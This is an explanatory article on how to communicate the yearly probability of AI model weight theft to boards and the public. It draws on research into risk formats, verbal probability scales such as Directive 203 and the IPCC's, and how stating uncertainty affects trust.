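Suppose a new security system cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Its seller can say that it halves the risk (the relative change) or that it prevents one theft per 100 developer-years (the absolute change). A cut from 40 per cent to 20 per cent also halves the risk, but it prevents 20 times as many thefts.

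In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 205 findings from 101 studies of how people interpret differences between probabilities. They rate as strong the evidence that a treatment seems more effective when its effect is given as a relative change instead of an absolute one, although only two findings compared the formats directly on this point. They also found moderate to strong evidence that relative changes influence people's intentions more. The same applies to alarming news. "The risk of theft has doubled" could describe a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so a journalist should report both figures.

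### From perception to behaviour

Changing how large a chance seems is much easier than changing what people do about it. Apart from the contrast between words and numbers, Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence of an effect on behaviour or intentions only for the "1 in X" format, stories and framing. Most of those findings are about intentions. Only one finding is about whether framing a single probability changes what people do, and they rate the evidence as insufficient.

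The experiments' findings on behaviour are also hard to apply to weight theft. A patient can refuse a drug, but most members of the public can do little about a developer's security beyond choosing which companies and policies to support. Directors and legislators do have decisions to make, but the experiments tested patients and other members of the public, and whether those people would take a pill is weak evidence of whether a board would delay a product.

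### When there are no 100 cases

The numbers in these health experiments usually have a clear reference class. If 12 in 100 patients get a headache from a drug, the icons stand for patients. Other fields often have a similar reference class. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Scottish forecasters could estimate how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* extends the research on pictures beyond health, but its gambles also have a reference class, because a gamble that succeeds four times in ten can be played repeatedly.

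There is no such reference class for one developer's weights. Nobody has watched 100 similar developers for a year and counted five thefts. If a company illustrates a 5 per cent estimate with 100 office buildings and colours five of them red, people will reasonably assume that the figure came from a count like that, when it is a judgement.

A more accurate label would be "100 ways next year could go", with a theft in five of them. A young woman in Athens explained the chance of rain similarly to Gigerenzer and colleagues, saying that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. People may misread the icons as the next 100 years and conclude that a theft is about 20 years away.

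The icons could also stand for the forecasters' own predictions: "When this panel says 5 per cent, the event happens about five times in 100." Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed similar wording for rain. But the statement is true only if the panel has a well-calibrated record, and that record would have to come mostly from forecasts of other events. A new panel has no record, so it would have to say that it expects the event to happen about five times in 100.

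Some of the health findings probably apply to weight theft better than others. "1 in 20" may well seem larger than "5 per cent" whatever the subject, and framing has influenced people's judgements in many settings. The findings on icon grids are less certain to apply, since part of the grids' appeal may be that each icon stands for a real person. An experiment could test this by showing people the same estimate of weight theft in icon grids with different labels and asking them what the coloured icons mean.

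### Coloured grids for company boards

Company boards often see risks in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and damage on the other. Colours show which risks need attention. An invented matrix for losses in one year might look like this.

| Chance in a year | Loss under $10 million | $10–100 million | Over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 5–20% | Green | Amber | Red |
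| Under 5% | Green | Green | Amber |

A risk matrix is quick to read and doesn't require exact figures, but Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) describes several serious faults in the format.

One problem with risk matrices is that very different risks can get the same colour. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing $110 million and a 4.9 per cent chance of losing $2 billion fall in the same amber square, although the second is 49 times as likely and about 18 times as costly. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

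A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 6 per cent chance of losing $11 million is rated amber, while a 4 per cent chance of losing $95 million is rated green. Yet the green risk's average loss is $3.8 million a year, nearly six times that of the amber one. Cox showed that such errors are worst when the more likely risks do less damage, and that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Weight theft may follow this pattern, since a retired model is probably easier to steal than a closely guarded new one and its theft would do less harm.

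He also pointed out that people have to use their own judgement to place a risk in the table when its consequences are uncertain. The theft of an unreleased model might cost its developer very little or several billion dollars, so two careful managers could put it in different columns.

The bottom row can also hide progress in preventing weight theft. If better security cuts the chance of losing $2 billion from 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the risk stays in that row and remains amber. Directors who look only at the colours will think that the spending on security achieved nothing. Cox advised using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them.

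### Loss exceedance curves

A loss exceedance curve shows the chance of losing at least a given amount. Insurers use these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and an analyst can draw one for weight theft.

The invented developer from the earlier example faces three possible thefts, no two of which can happen in the same year. Criminals could take a retired model (a 3 per cent chance), which would cost the developer $5 million. An employee could take the current model (1.5 per cent), which would cost $200 million. A foreign state could copy an unreleased model (0.5 per cent), which would cost $2 billion.

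All three thefts cost at least $5 million, so the chance of losing that much is 3 + 1.5 + 0.5, or 5 per cent. Only the last two cost $200 million or more, so the chance of losing that much is 2 per cent.

| Loss of at least | Chance now | With better protection for retired models | With stricter checks on employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| $200 million | 2% | 2% | 1% |
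| $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The third column shows the case where better protection cuts the chance of losing a retired model from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The fourth shows the case where the checks cut the chance of theft by an employee from 1.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The checks would prevent fewer thefts than the better protection, but they would halve the chance of losing $200 million or more.

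A board can also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. If the directors will tolerate no more than a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 million or more, the developer is over the limit now but would be within it with the stricter checks. The matrix can't show this, because the risk from employees would be amber with or without those checks.

Real losses vary more than three fixed amounts, so an analyst would normally simulate thousands of years of losses, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. If losses reach $200 million in 200 of 10,000 simulated years, the curve shows a 2 per cent chance of losing at least that much. The smooth curve can look more scientific than the guesses it is based on. If the estimate for a foreign state should be 3 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, the chance of losing at least $2 billion is six times what the curve shows.

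A curve also takes more explaining than a matrix. A director might read the 5 per cent beside "$5 million" as the chance of losing exactly that amount, when it is the chance of losing at least that amount. Ancker and colleagues list neither format among the graphics in their review, so the health research offers little guidance on which one directors understand better. A company can find out by asking its directors, before they vote, what one point on the curve means.

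## Should the estimate be given in words, in numbers or in both?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

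Kent then asked the other members of the board that had worked on the estimate what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent. They had all approved the sentence while disagreeing about how likely an attack was. Directors who approve a report calling weight theft "a serious possibility" could disagree in the same way, and nobody would notice unless someone asked for a number.

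Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable", for example, meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12 percentage points. They decided that analysts should use "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, and should never strengthen it with words like "serious". Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed at it, and Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate.

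### Two official scales

ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, now gives analysts a scale of this kind in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale. The version below comes from the guidelines for the IPCC's fourth report.

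| Directive 203 | Chance | IPCC | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | Over 66% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | Over 90% |
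| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | Over 99% |

The two scales use many of the same words for different chances. A 15 per cent chance is "very unlikely" under the directive but "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so a 0.5 per cent chance is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The directive's categories share only their endpoints. The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood.

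A scale like this can make writers more consistent with each other. It helps readers only if they know the definitions and use them.

### How readers understand the scales

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's scale on 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' writers meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click through to the table of definitions, a third could see the numerical range by holding the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

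The researchers compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the part the two shared by the full span they covered together. The official range for "very unlikely" was 5 to 20 per cent. If someone thought it meant 1 to 15 per cent, the two ranges shared 10 points (5 to 15) out of a span of 19 (1 to 20), an overlap of 53 per cent.

| How people saw the definitions | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
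|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over had little effect, partly because most people ignored them. Only 47 per cent of those with a link ever clicked on it, and they did so for about two of the eight statements. If a company defines "low risk" in an appendix, many of its readers will probably never see the definition.

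When the range was given in brackets, people could score well by copying it. The experiment therefore shows that they noticed the numbers and accepted them as what the authors meant, but not that they would have made better decisions.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, found a similar pattern with the IPCC's words. They asked 223 people at an American university to interpret 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. People's best estimates fell outside the official ranges 53 per cent of the time when the text gave only words, and 41 per cent of the time when it also gave numbers.

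Their results for small chances are the most useful for explaining the risk of weight theft. Without numbers in the text, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33 per cent. With numbers, the median fell to 24 per cent for "unlikely" and 17 per cent for "very unlikely", although the text defined "very unlikely" as less than 10 per cent.

The wording of the sentences may have caused some of that confusion. The researchers had reworded several so that each phrase appeared equally often, which produced sentences such as "it is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who lost track of the two negatives would give a high number for "unlikely". The wording can't explain all of the confusion, because other studies also find that people interpret extreme phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than intended.

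A larger study, Budescu, Por and colleagues' *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) summarises its almost 11,000 responses in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people interpreted the probabilities in the IPCC's statements as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range beside the word brought people's interpretations closer to the official meaning and made them more alike across languages.

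Another option is to redefine the words to match how people already use them. Budescu reports that a scale built from Americans' own interpretations matched about 40 per cent of Australian and British readings, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's scale. But this would not help much with weight theft. People use "very unlikely" for chances well above 10 per cent, so a scale that follows their usage has even fewer words for a chance of 1 or 2 per cent.

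The same shortage of words affects surgery. Ear, nose and throat surgeons usually describe the risks of an operation in words, which laypeople often understand differently. Researchers asked laypeople for words that would distinguish ten probabilities relevant to surgery, but the laypeople could not supply them.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but make people think about different outcomes. People who hear that a flood is "unlikely" tend to think of reasons it won't happen, such as the house being far from the river, while people who hear that there is "a small possibility" of a flood tend to think of reasons it might. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

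*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the second, 481 British residents read climate forecasts that used one of two phrases for probability.

| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability people understood | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
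| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Linked the phrase to an outcome that no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

People who read "unlikely" gave a slightly higher probability than those who read "a small possibility", yet nearly all of them chose a reason why the event would not happen. They were also more likely to think that the scientist disagreed with others. Phrases without a negative prefix can also lead people to choose reasons against the event. In the first experiment, 86 per cent of people who read "the likelihood is low" did so. A company that calls the likelihood of theft "low" may leave readers thinking about why its weights are safe, even if it meant to warn them.

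The effect of the wording on what people feel or do is less clear. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) warns that calling a 20 per cent chance of extreme sea-level rise "unlikely" may make the public less willing to support precautions. Juanchich and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. In their fifth experiment, with 802 people, the wording made no difference to how concerned people were. In the sixth, people were more concerned about rising temperatures when they read the positive phrase. They also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

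The researchers recommend positive phrases, such as "a small chance", partly because these make scientists seem to agree. That is a good reason in climate science, where scientists broadly agree, but a poor one for weight theft, because experts disagree about how capable states are and how often they will try. A forecaster who chose a positive phrase to make the experts sound united would mislead people.

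Numbers also influence whether people think about an event happening or not happening. In the fifth experiment, a "10–33%" chance made people think about the event happening, much as "a small probability" did. "A 5 per cent chance of theft" is therefore not perfectly neutral, but readers can at least see how small the chance is.

### The arguments for words

One argument for words is that the evidence about weight theft is vague, so the estimate should be vague too. "Five per cent" can sound like a measurement when it is someone's judgement. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection to numbers when Alan Barnes began putting them beside the words in its reports, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues describe the trial, which ran from 2004 to 2011. Barnes reported that staff got used to the numbers and that readers of the reports could see more clearly how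 uncertain the analysts were.

Words also add vagueness of their own. A quarter of the people Budescu and colleagues tested thought "very likely" meant less than 70 per cent, but the IPCC used it to mean more than 90 per cent. A forecaster can express doubt more accurately with a range of numbers, such as "between 2 and 10 per cent". Readers respond to the width of a range. When the researchers narrowed the ranges printed in the text, people's own ranges for "very unlikely" shrank from 20 percentage points to 12.

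Exact percentages can hold information that broad verbal categories lose. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to the categories that word scales allow, including the directive's seven. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, which counts against another objection to numbers, that nobody can judge world events finely enough for exact percentages to mean anything.

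This finding may not carry over fully to weight theft, because the tournament's forecasters learned how most of their questions turned out. A distinction between 5 and 6 per cent would be hard to defend. But a forecaster who can tell 6 per cent from 18 per cent can't convey the difference using the directive's terms, because both fall under "very unlikely".

In another set of experiments, Friedman and colleagues found that national security professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is evidence against the worry that numbers make decision makers too bold. But they also found that people who estimated probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially the worst estimators. So numbers may be safer for the directors who receive an estimate than for an untrained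 manager who has to produce one.

Forecasters also prefer words, while the people who receive forecasts tend to prefer numbers. According to *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, speakers use words more often when the uncertainty comes from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers more often when it comes from a range of known outcomes. The difference shrank greatly when the words and numbers were equally precise. This suggests that speakers mostly want to be vague, which a range of numbers also allows.

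A forecaster may prefer words for a less respectable reason: "unlikely" is hard to prove wrong. If thieves take the weights, he can say that unlikely things sometimes happen. Numbers let others check his record, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts.

Numbers don't always protect a forecaster's reputation, though. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, looked at forecasts that gave an event a low probability. Forecasters who had used numbers were seen as more credible than those who had used words if the event happened, but less credible if it didn't. A company that expects no theft this year therefore has a small incentive to say "unlikely", even if a number would tell people more.

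Words are most useful in conversation, because a listener can ask what they mean, as the State Department official asked Kent, and the reader of a published report usually can't. A commentator in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, calls the directive's scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says that some of the best intelligence work happens in quick emails and phone calls. If an official only needs to know whether an event is more likely than not, "likely" may be enough. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people in the intelligence world broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed much more about many other expressions.

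Words are not clearly easier for people who struggle with numbers, either. Wintle and colleagues found that people with weaker number skills interpreted the words in ways that were further from their official meanings. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, just over a tenth of those who saw only words gave best, lowest and highest estimates that were all within one percentage point of 50 per cent. Some of them may have been unable to connect the words with numbers at all.

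### Numbers alone, or numbers with words?

Most of the experiments compared words alone with words and numbers together, so they could not show whether the words added anything. Mandel and Irwin also tested numbers alone, using NATO's probability scale. People who saw only "10% to 40%" understood the estimate as well as those who saw "unlikely" followed by the same range. Both groups did much better than people who saw only "unlikely".

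Adding a word to a number can mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and did so far more when the text also called the side effect "common".

A range in brackets can also be misunderstood. In "unlikely (20–45%)", the range only defines the word. The analyst may be fairly sure that the chance is 22 per cent, but a reader could reasonably take 20 to 45 per cent as the analyst's own estimate. To avoid this, Budescu proposes that authors print a narrower range whenever their evidence supports one, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

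A forecaster should also give both ends of a range. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people interpreted "unlikely" as further from 50 per cent when the text gave the range as "0–33%" than when it gave "< 33%".

### A small chance of a very costly theft

Words convey probability worst when an event is unlikely but would cause great damage. The table shows how the three scales would label different yearly chances of theft.

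| Yearly chance | Kent's chart | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No phrase | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 5% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance or very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 15% | No phrase | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The IPCC's "unlikely" covers every chance in the table, although a narrower phrase fits the first two better. A board told only that a theft is "unlikely" can't tell whether the yearly chance is 1 per cent or 30 per cent. If the theft of an unreleased model would cost $2 billion, the average loss is $20 million a year at 1 per cent and $600 million at 30 per cent. Over five independent years, the chance of at least one theft is about 5 per cent in the first case and 83 per cent in the second.

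Even a narrow category can be too wide to base a decision on. The $1 million precaution in the earlier example pays for itself only if the chance of a loss is above 2 per cent. Under the directive, "almost no chance" means anything from 1 to 5 per cent, so directors given that phrase still wouldn't know whether to buy the precaution.

Replacing "unlikely" with "a small chance" may stop people from dismissing the risk of theft, but it may also lead them to overestimate it. Participants in the climate experiments understood "a small possibility" as 15 to 19 per cent on average. If people read a statement about theft the same way, a forecaster who means 1 per cent would leave them with a figure more than ten times too high.

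Nobody has run these experiments on estimates of weight theft, and people may understand the words differently when they are thinking about hackers instead of the climate. That uncertainty is a reason to print the number. A developer could write "we think there is about a 5 per cent chance of theft this year" or, if its reviewers can't be that exact, "between 2 and 10 per cent". If it also wants a phrase for readers who skip numbers, "a small but real chance" would suit a harmful theft better than "unlikely", as long as the number is in the same sentence.

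## How should doubt about the estimate be explained, and does it cost trust?

A developer that puts the chance of theft "between 2 and 10 per cent" admits that it doesn't know the exact figure, but readers can't tell why from the range alone. Its reviewers may disagree, or they may agree but have seen too little of its security. Scientists and policymakers often assume that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less, and researchers have tested that assumption on thousands of readers.

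### Doubt about the number and doubt about the evidence

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the quantity being estimated, and a forecaster can express it as a range. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence, and usually appears as a list of caveats, such as "our reviewers relied on last year's audit and could not inspect the company's cloud provider".

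Their example is a coin that somebody has flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, and hardly anyone would put a wide range around that. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, and then the calculation would be wrong. Similarly, five reviewers might all put the chance of theft at 4 or 5 per cent because they trusted the company's own description of its defences. The narrow range would not show that nobody had checked the description.

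A single label can confuse people if it doesn't make clear whether it describes the strength of the evidence or the size of the danger. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally convincing. Many people think this means they are equally dangerous. A "red" rating for weight theft would be just as unclear if it could mean either a high chance of theft or strong evidence of a small chance.

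Van der Bles and colleagues list nine ways to express direct uncertainty, from the most precise to a flat denial that any exists. The examples below are invented.

| Form | Applied to weight theft |
|---|---|
| 1. Full probability distribution | A curve showing how plausible the reviewers find every figure from 0 to 100% |
| 2. Summary of a distribution | "5%, and we are 90% sure that a full inspection would put it between 1 and 15%" |
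| 3. Range or rounded figure | "Between 2 and 10%" |
| 4. Category from a published scale | "Very unlikely", which the scale defines as 5–20% |
| 5. Qualifying word | "Roughly 5%" |
| 6. List of possibilities | "It is 1% if the new system works and 40% if it doesn't" |
| 7. Statement that uncertainty exists | "5%, but we could be wrong" |
| 8. No mention of uncertainty | "5%" |
| 9. Denial of uncertainty | "There is no doubt that our weights are safe" |

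The eighth form is common even in medicine, where one calculator tells patients that their ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke "is 12.3%". US Vice President Dick Cheney used the ninth in August 2002, when he said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Investigators found no active ones after the invasion of Iraq.

Experts' doubts can also disappear before their assessment reaches the public. The British government published its case about Iraq's weapons in September 2002. An official inquiry later found no deliberate distortion, but found that the published document had dropped or blurred warnings in the secret assessments. A company's press office could do the same to its reviewers' caveats, so the reviewers should ask to see the final text.

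### What the ends of a range mean

Suppose a report puts the yearly chance of theft at "4 to 30 per cent". This range may run from the lowest to the highest estimate given by seven expert reviewers. An eighth reviewer could widen it but never narrow it, so asking more people can make the estimate look less certain. The range also doesn't show where most reviewers stand, since six of the seven might have said 4 or 5 per cent.

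The same range could describe one expert's doubt. She puts the chance of theft at 12 per cent, but she thinks a full inspection could change her estimate to anything between 4 and 30 per cent.

The range could also come from a computer model that drew its inputs from plausible ranges thousands of times, as Murray and colleagues' did for cyberattacks. If 90 per cent of the results fell between 4 and 30 per cent, that range would reflect doubt about the inputs but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. That omission can be serious. One survey estimated about 601,000 violent deaths in the Iraq war, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 426,000 to 794,000. Another estimated 151,000, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them did not contain the true figure.

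A director needs to know where the range came from because each source calls for a different response. If the reviewers disagree, she can ask them why. If one expert is unsure, an inspection may help. If a model produced the range, someone should question its inputs.

President Obama faced a similar spread of estimates in the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 per cent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60 per cent (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*). When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that recent successes had made counterterrorism staff trust their methods. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence.

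Obama later recalled estimates ranging from 30 or 40 per cent to 80 or 90 per cent, and said he had told the meeting that it was "basically 50–50". That summary is lower than the midpoint of the figures he listed, and it leaves out the reasons for the estimates. In an interview with WUSF (2014), Jeffrey Friedman argued that people can make good use of subjective estimates, especially if they keep each expert's perspective in mind.

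Ranges based on judgement may also be too narrow. Friedman studied about 2,000 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). According to The Japan Times (2025), the officials came from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and he analysed more than 60,000 of their assessments and found that they tended to be overconfident. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident. Still, unless a panel has a good record, readers should allow for some chance that the true figure lies outside its range.

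### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires American intelligence analysts to state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must also explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in their knowledge.

The separation is useful because two estimates of 5 per cent can rest on very different evidence, as in the earlier example of the hidden flaw. The difference can affect major decisions. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush in 2007 that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but could offer this judgement only with "low confidence" because his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme. Bush decided not to attack the reactor, partly for that reason.

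But "low confidence" is vague. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it can refer to three separate questions, which the table applies to weight theft.

| Question | A reason for more confidence | A reason for less |
|---|---|---|
| How reliable is the evidence? | Testers tried to copy a dummy file | The reviewers read only the company's summary |
| How far could reasonable experts disagree? | From 4 to 6% | From 1 to 40% |
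| How much could new information change the estimate? | No further tests are possible this year | An audit next month could double the figure |

An estimate can be speculative even when more study is unlikely to change it. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 relies heavily on speculation, and experts can reasonably disagree about it. But another month of study would probably change few minds, so there is little reason to wait for it. The same is probably true of the chance that a foreign state will try to steal a model's weights.

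People can use these distinctions when somebody spells them out. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 223 national security professionals to judge proposals such as a raid to free hostages. For the raid, analysts gave either a 60 or a 75 per cent chance that the hostages were in the building. The researchers also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how far they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their view. Each factor influenced the professionals' judgements. In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training could also tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

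A confidence label without an explanation works much less well. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave people descriptions of military operations that included both a probability and a confidence level. Higher confidence should have led them to give narrower ranges, but in experiments with 275 and 796 people, they did not interpret the confidence level correctly in either their ranges or their decisions. In a further experiment with 510 people, explaining why the analyst was unsure made participants' approval of the operation match the confidence level more closely.

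A study from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, reports that senior officials' questions also revealed confusion when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence. If a developer writes "we have high confidence that theft is unlikely", some readers may conclude that theft is almost impossible. It would be clearer to write: "We think there is a 5 per cent chance of theft this year. Our reviewers have not yet inspected the cloud provider, and the figure could change a lot when they do in March."

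### The effect on trust

The main evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a vague warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

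The table combines the four online experiments. It shows each change relative to the typical variation between people, so −0.15 is a small effect and 0.88 is a large one.

| Compared with the figure alone | Adding a range | Adding a vague warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |

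People noticed the range and trusted the figure slightly less, which is reasonable if they had assumed it was exact. They did not clearly think worse of those who produced it. The vague warning reduced trust more, perhaps because it left people to imagine how wrong the figure might be.

Putting "estimated" before a number had no detectable effect on how certain people thought it was, so "an estimated 5 per cent" does little to warn readers that the figure is uncertain. In the third experiment, a range lowered trust in the figure when it replaced the central number, but not when it appeared beside that number. "5 per cent (between 2 and 10)" may therefore preserve trust better than "2 to 10 per cent".

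Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how certain people thought the unemployment figure was, probably because they had no way of knowing what a wide range looked like. A forecaster who gives "1 to 40 per cent" should add that this range is very wide and that 1 per cent would call for different precautions from 40 per cent.

In an experiment on migration to Britain, people with negative views of immigration trusted the official figure less, but the range and the vague warning affected them in much the same way as everyone else. There was little sign that they seized on the doubt because they disliked what the number implied.

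In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website in October 2019, readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw the plain number did. The range had no significant effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

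*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague warning of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

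Their second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to weight theft because half the participants read a forecast. It predicted about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. The vague warning again reduced trust in the number, but this time had no significant effect on trust in the source. The press release on Scimex, *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, mentions only the first study, so it makes the loss of trust in the source look more consistent than it was.

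Kerr and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. In their own studies, admitting uncertainty never increased trust. A developer should therefore not expect giving a range to increase public trust, though any loss is probably small.

That loss of trust could be larger for weight theft. Most of these experiments concerned official statistics or scientific estimates, but a developer has a commercial interest in seeming secure, so people may suspect that it chose a range to hide bad news. The experiments also tested direct uncertainty, whereas the bigger problem for weight theft is usually poor evidence, and van der Bles and colleagues left reactions to that for future research.

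### When nobody can agree on a probability

*Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 413 experiments published up to 2020 and sorted them by how deep the uncertainty was. Uncertainty is shallow when people can give each outcome a probability, as with dice, medium when they can only rank the outcomes by likelihood, and deep when they can list the outcomes but not rank them.

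Of the 413 experiments, 288 dealt only with shallow uncertainty, 44 only with medium, and 59 with both, so at most 22 could have included deep uncertainty. Only 37 of the 413 measured trust. The researchers used software to find the most relevant studies rather than trying to include every one, but a more complete search probably wouldn't reverse such a large imbalance.

Weight theft doesn't fit into one level of uncertainty. A forecaster who says "5 per cent" treats the uncertainty as shallow, although there is no agreed way to get that figure from the evidence. Most specialists would say that a state's top-priority operation is more likely to succeed than an amateur's attempt, even if they couldn't put a number on either. But whether a state will launch such an operation this year is closer to deep uncertainty.

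Lammers and colleagues suggest using scenarios when uncertainty is deep, because they help people prepare for surprises without implying that anyone can predict them. A developer could write: "We cannot say how likely a state is to make a top-priority attempt to steal our model weights. If one did so this year, we think it would probably succeed." This is more honest than inventing a percentage for the attempt. But a board couldn't use it to work out how much to spend, and there is little evidence on how non-experts would react to it.

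### Disagreement between experts

Van der Bles and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people react differently to disagreement between experts than to other causes of uncertainty, such as poor measurements. There is better evidence that agreement between experts can make people too confident. *How to communicate uncertainty* (Vicol, 2020), a briefing for fact-checkers, describes seven studies with more than 6,700 people. When several sources called an event "likely", people moved towards thinking it "very likely", even if the sources all relied on the same data.

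The same thing happened with chances below 50 per cent. So if three reviewers read the same audit and each call theft "unlikely", a board could conclude that it is very unlikely. Numbers are less likely to have this effect, and it also helps to tell the board that all three opinions rest on one audit.

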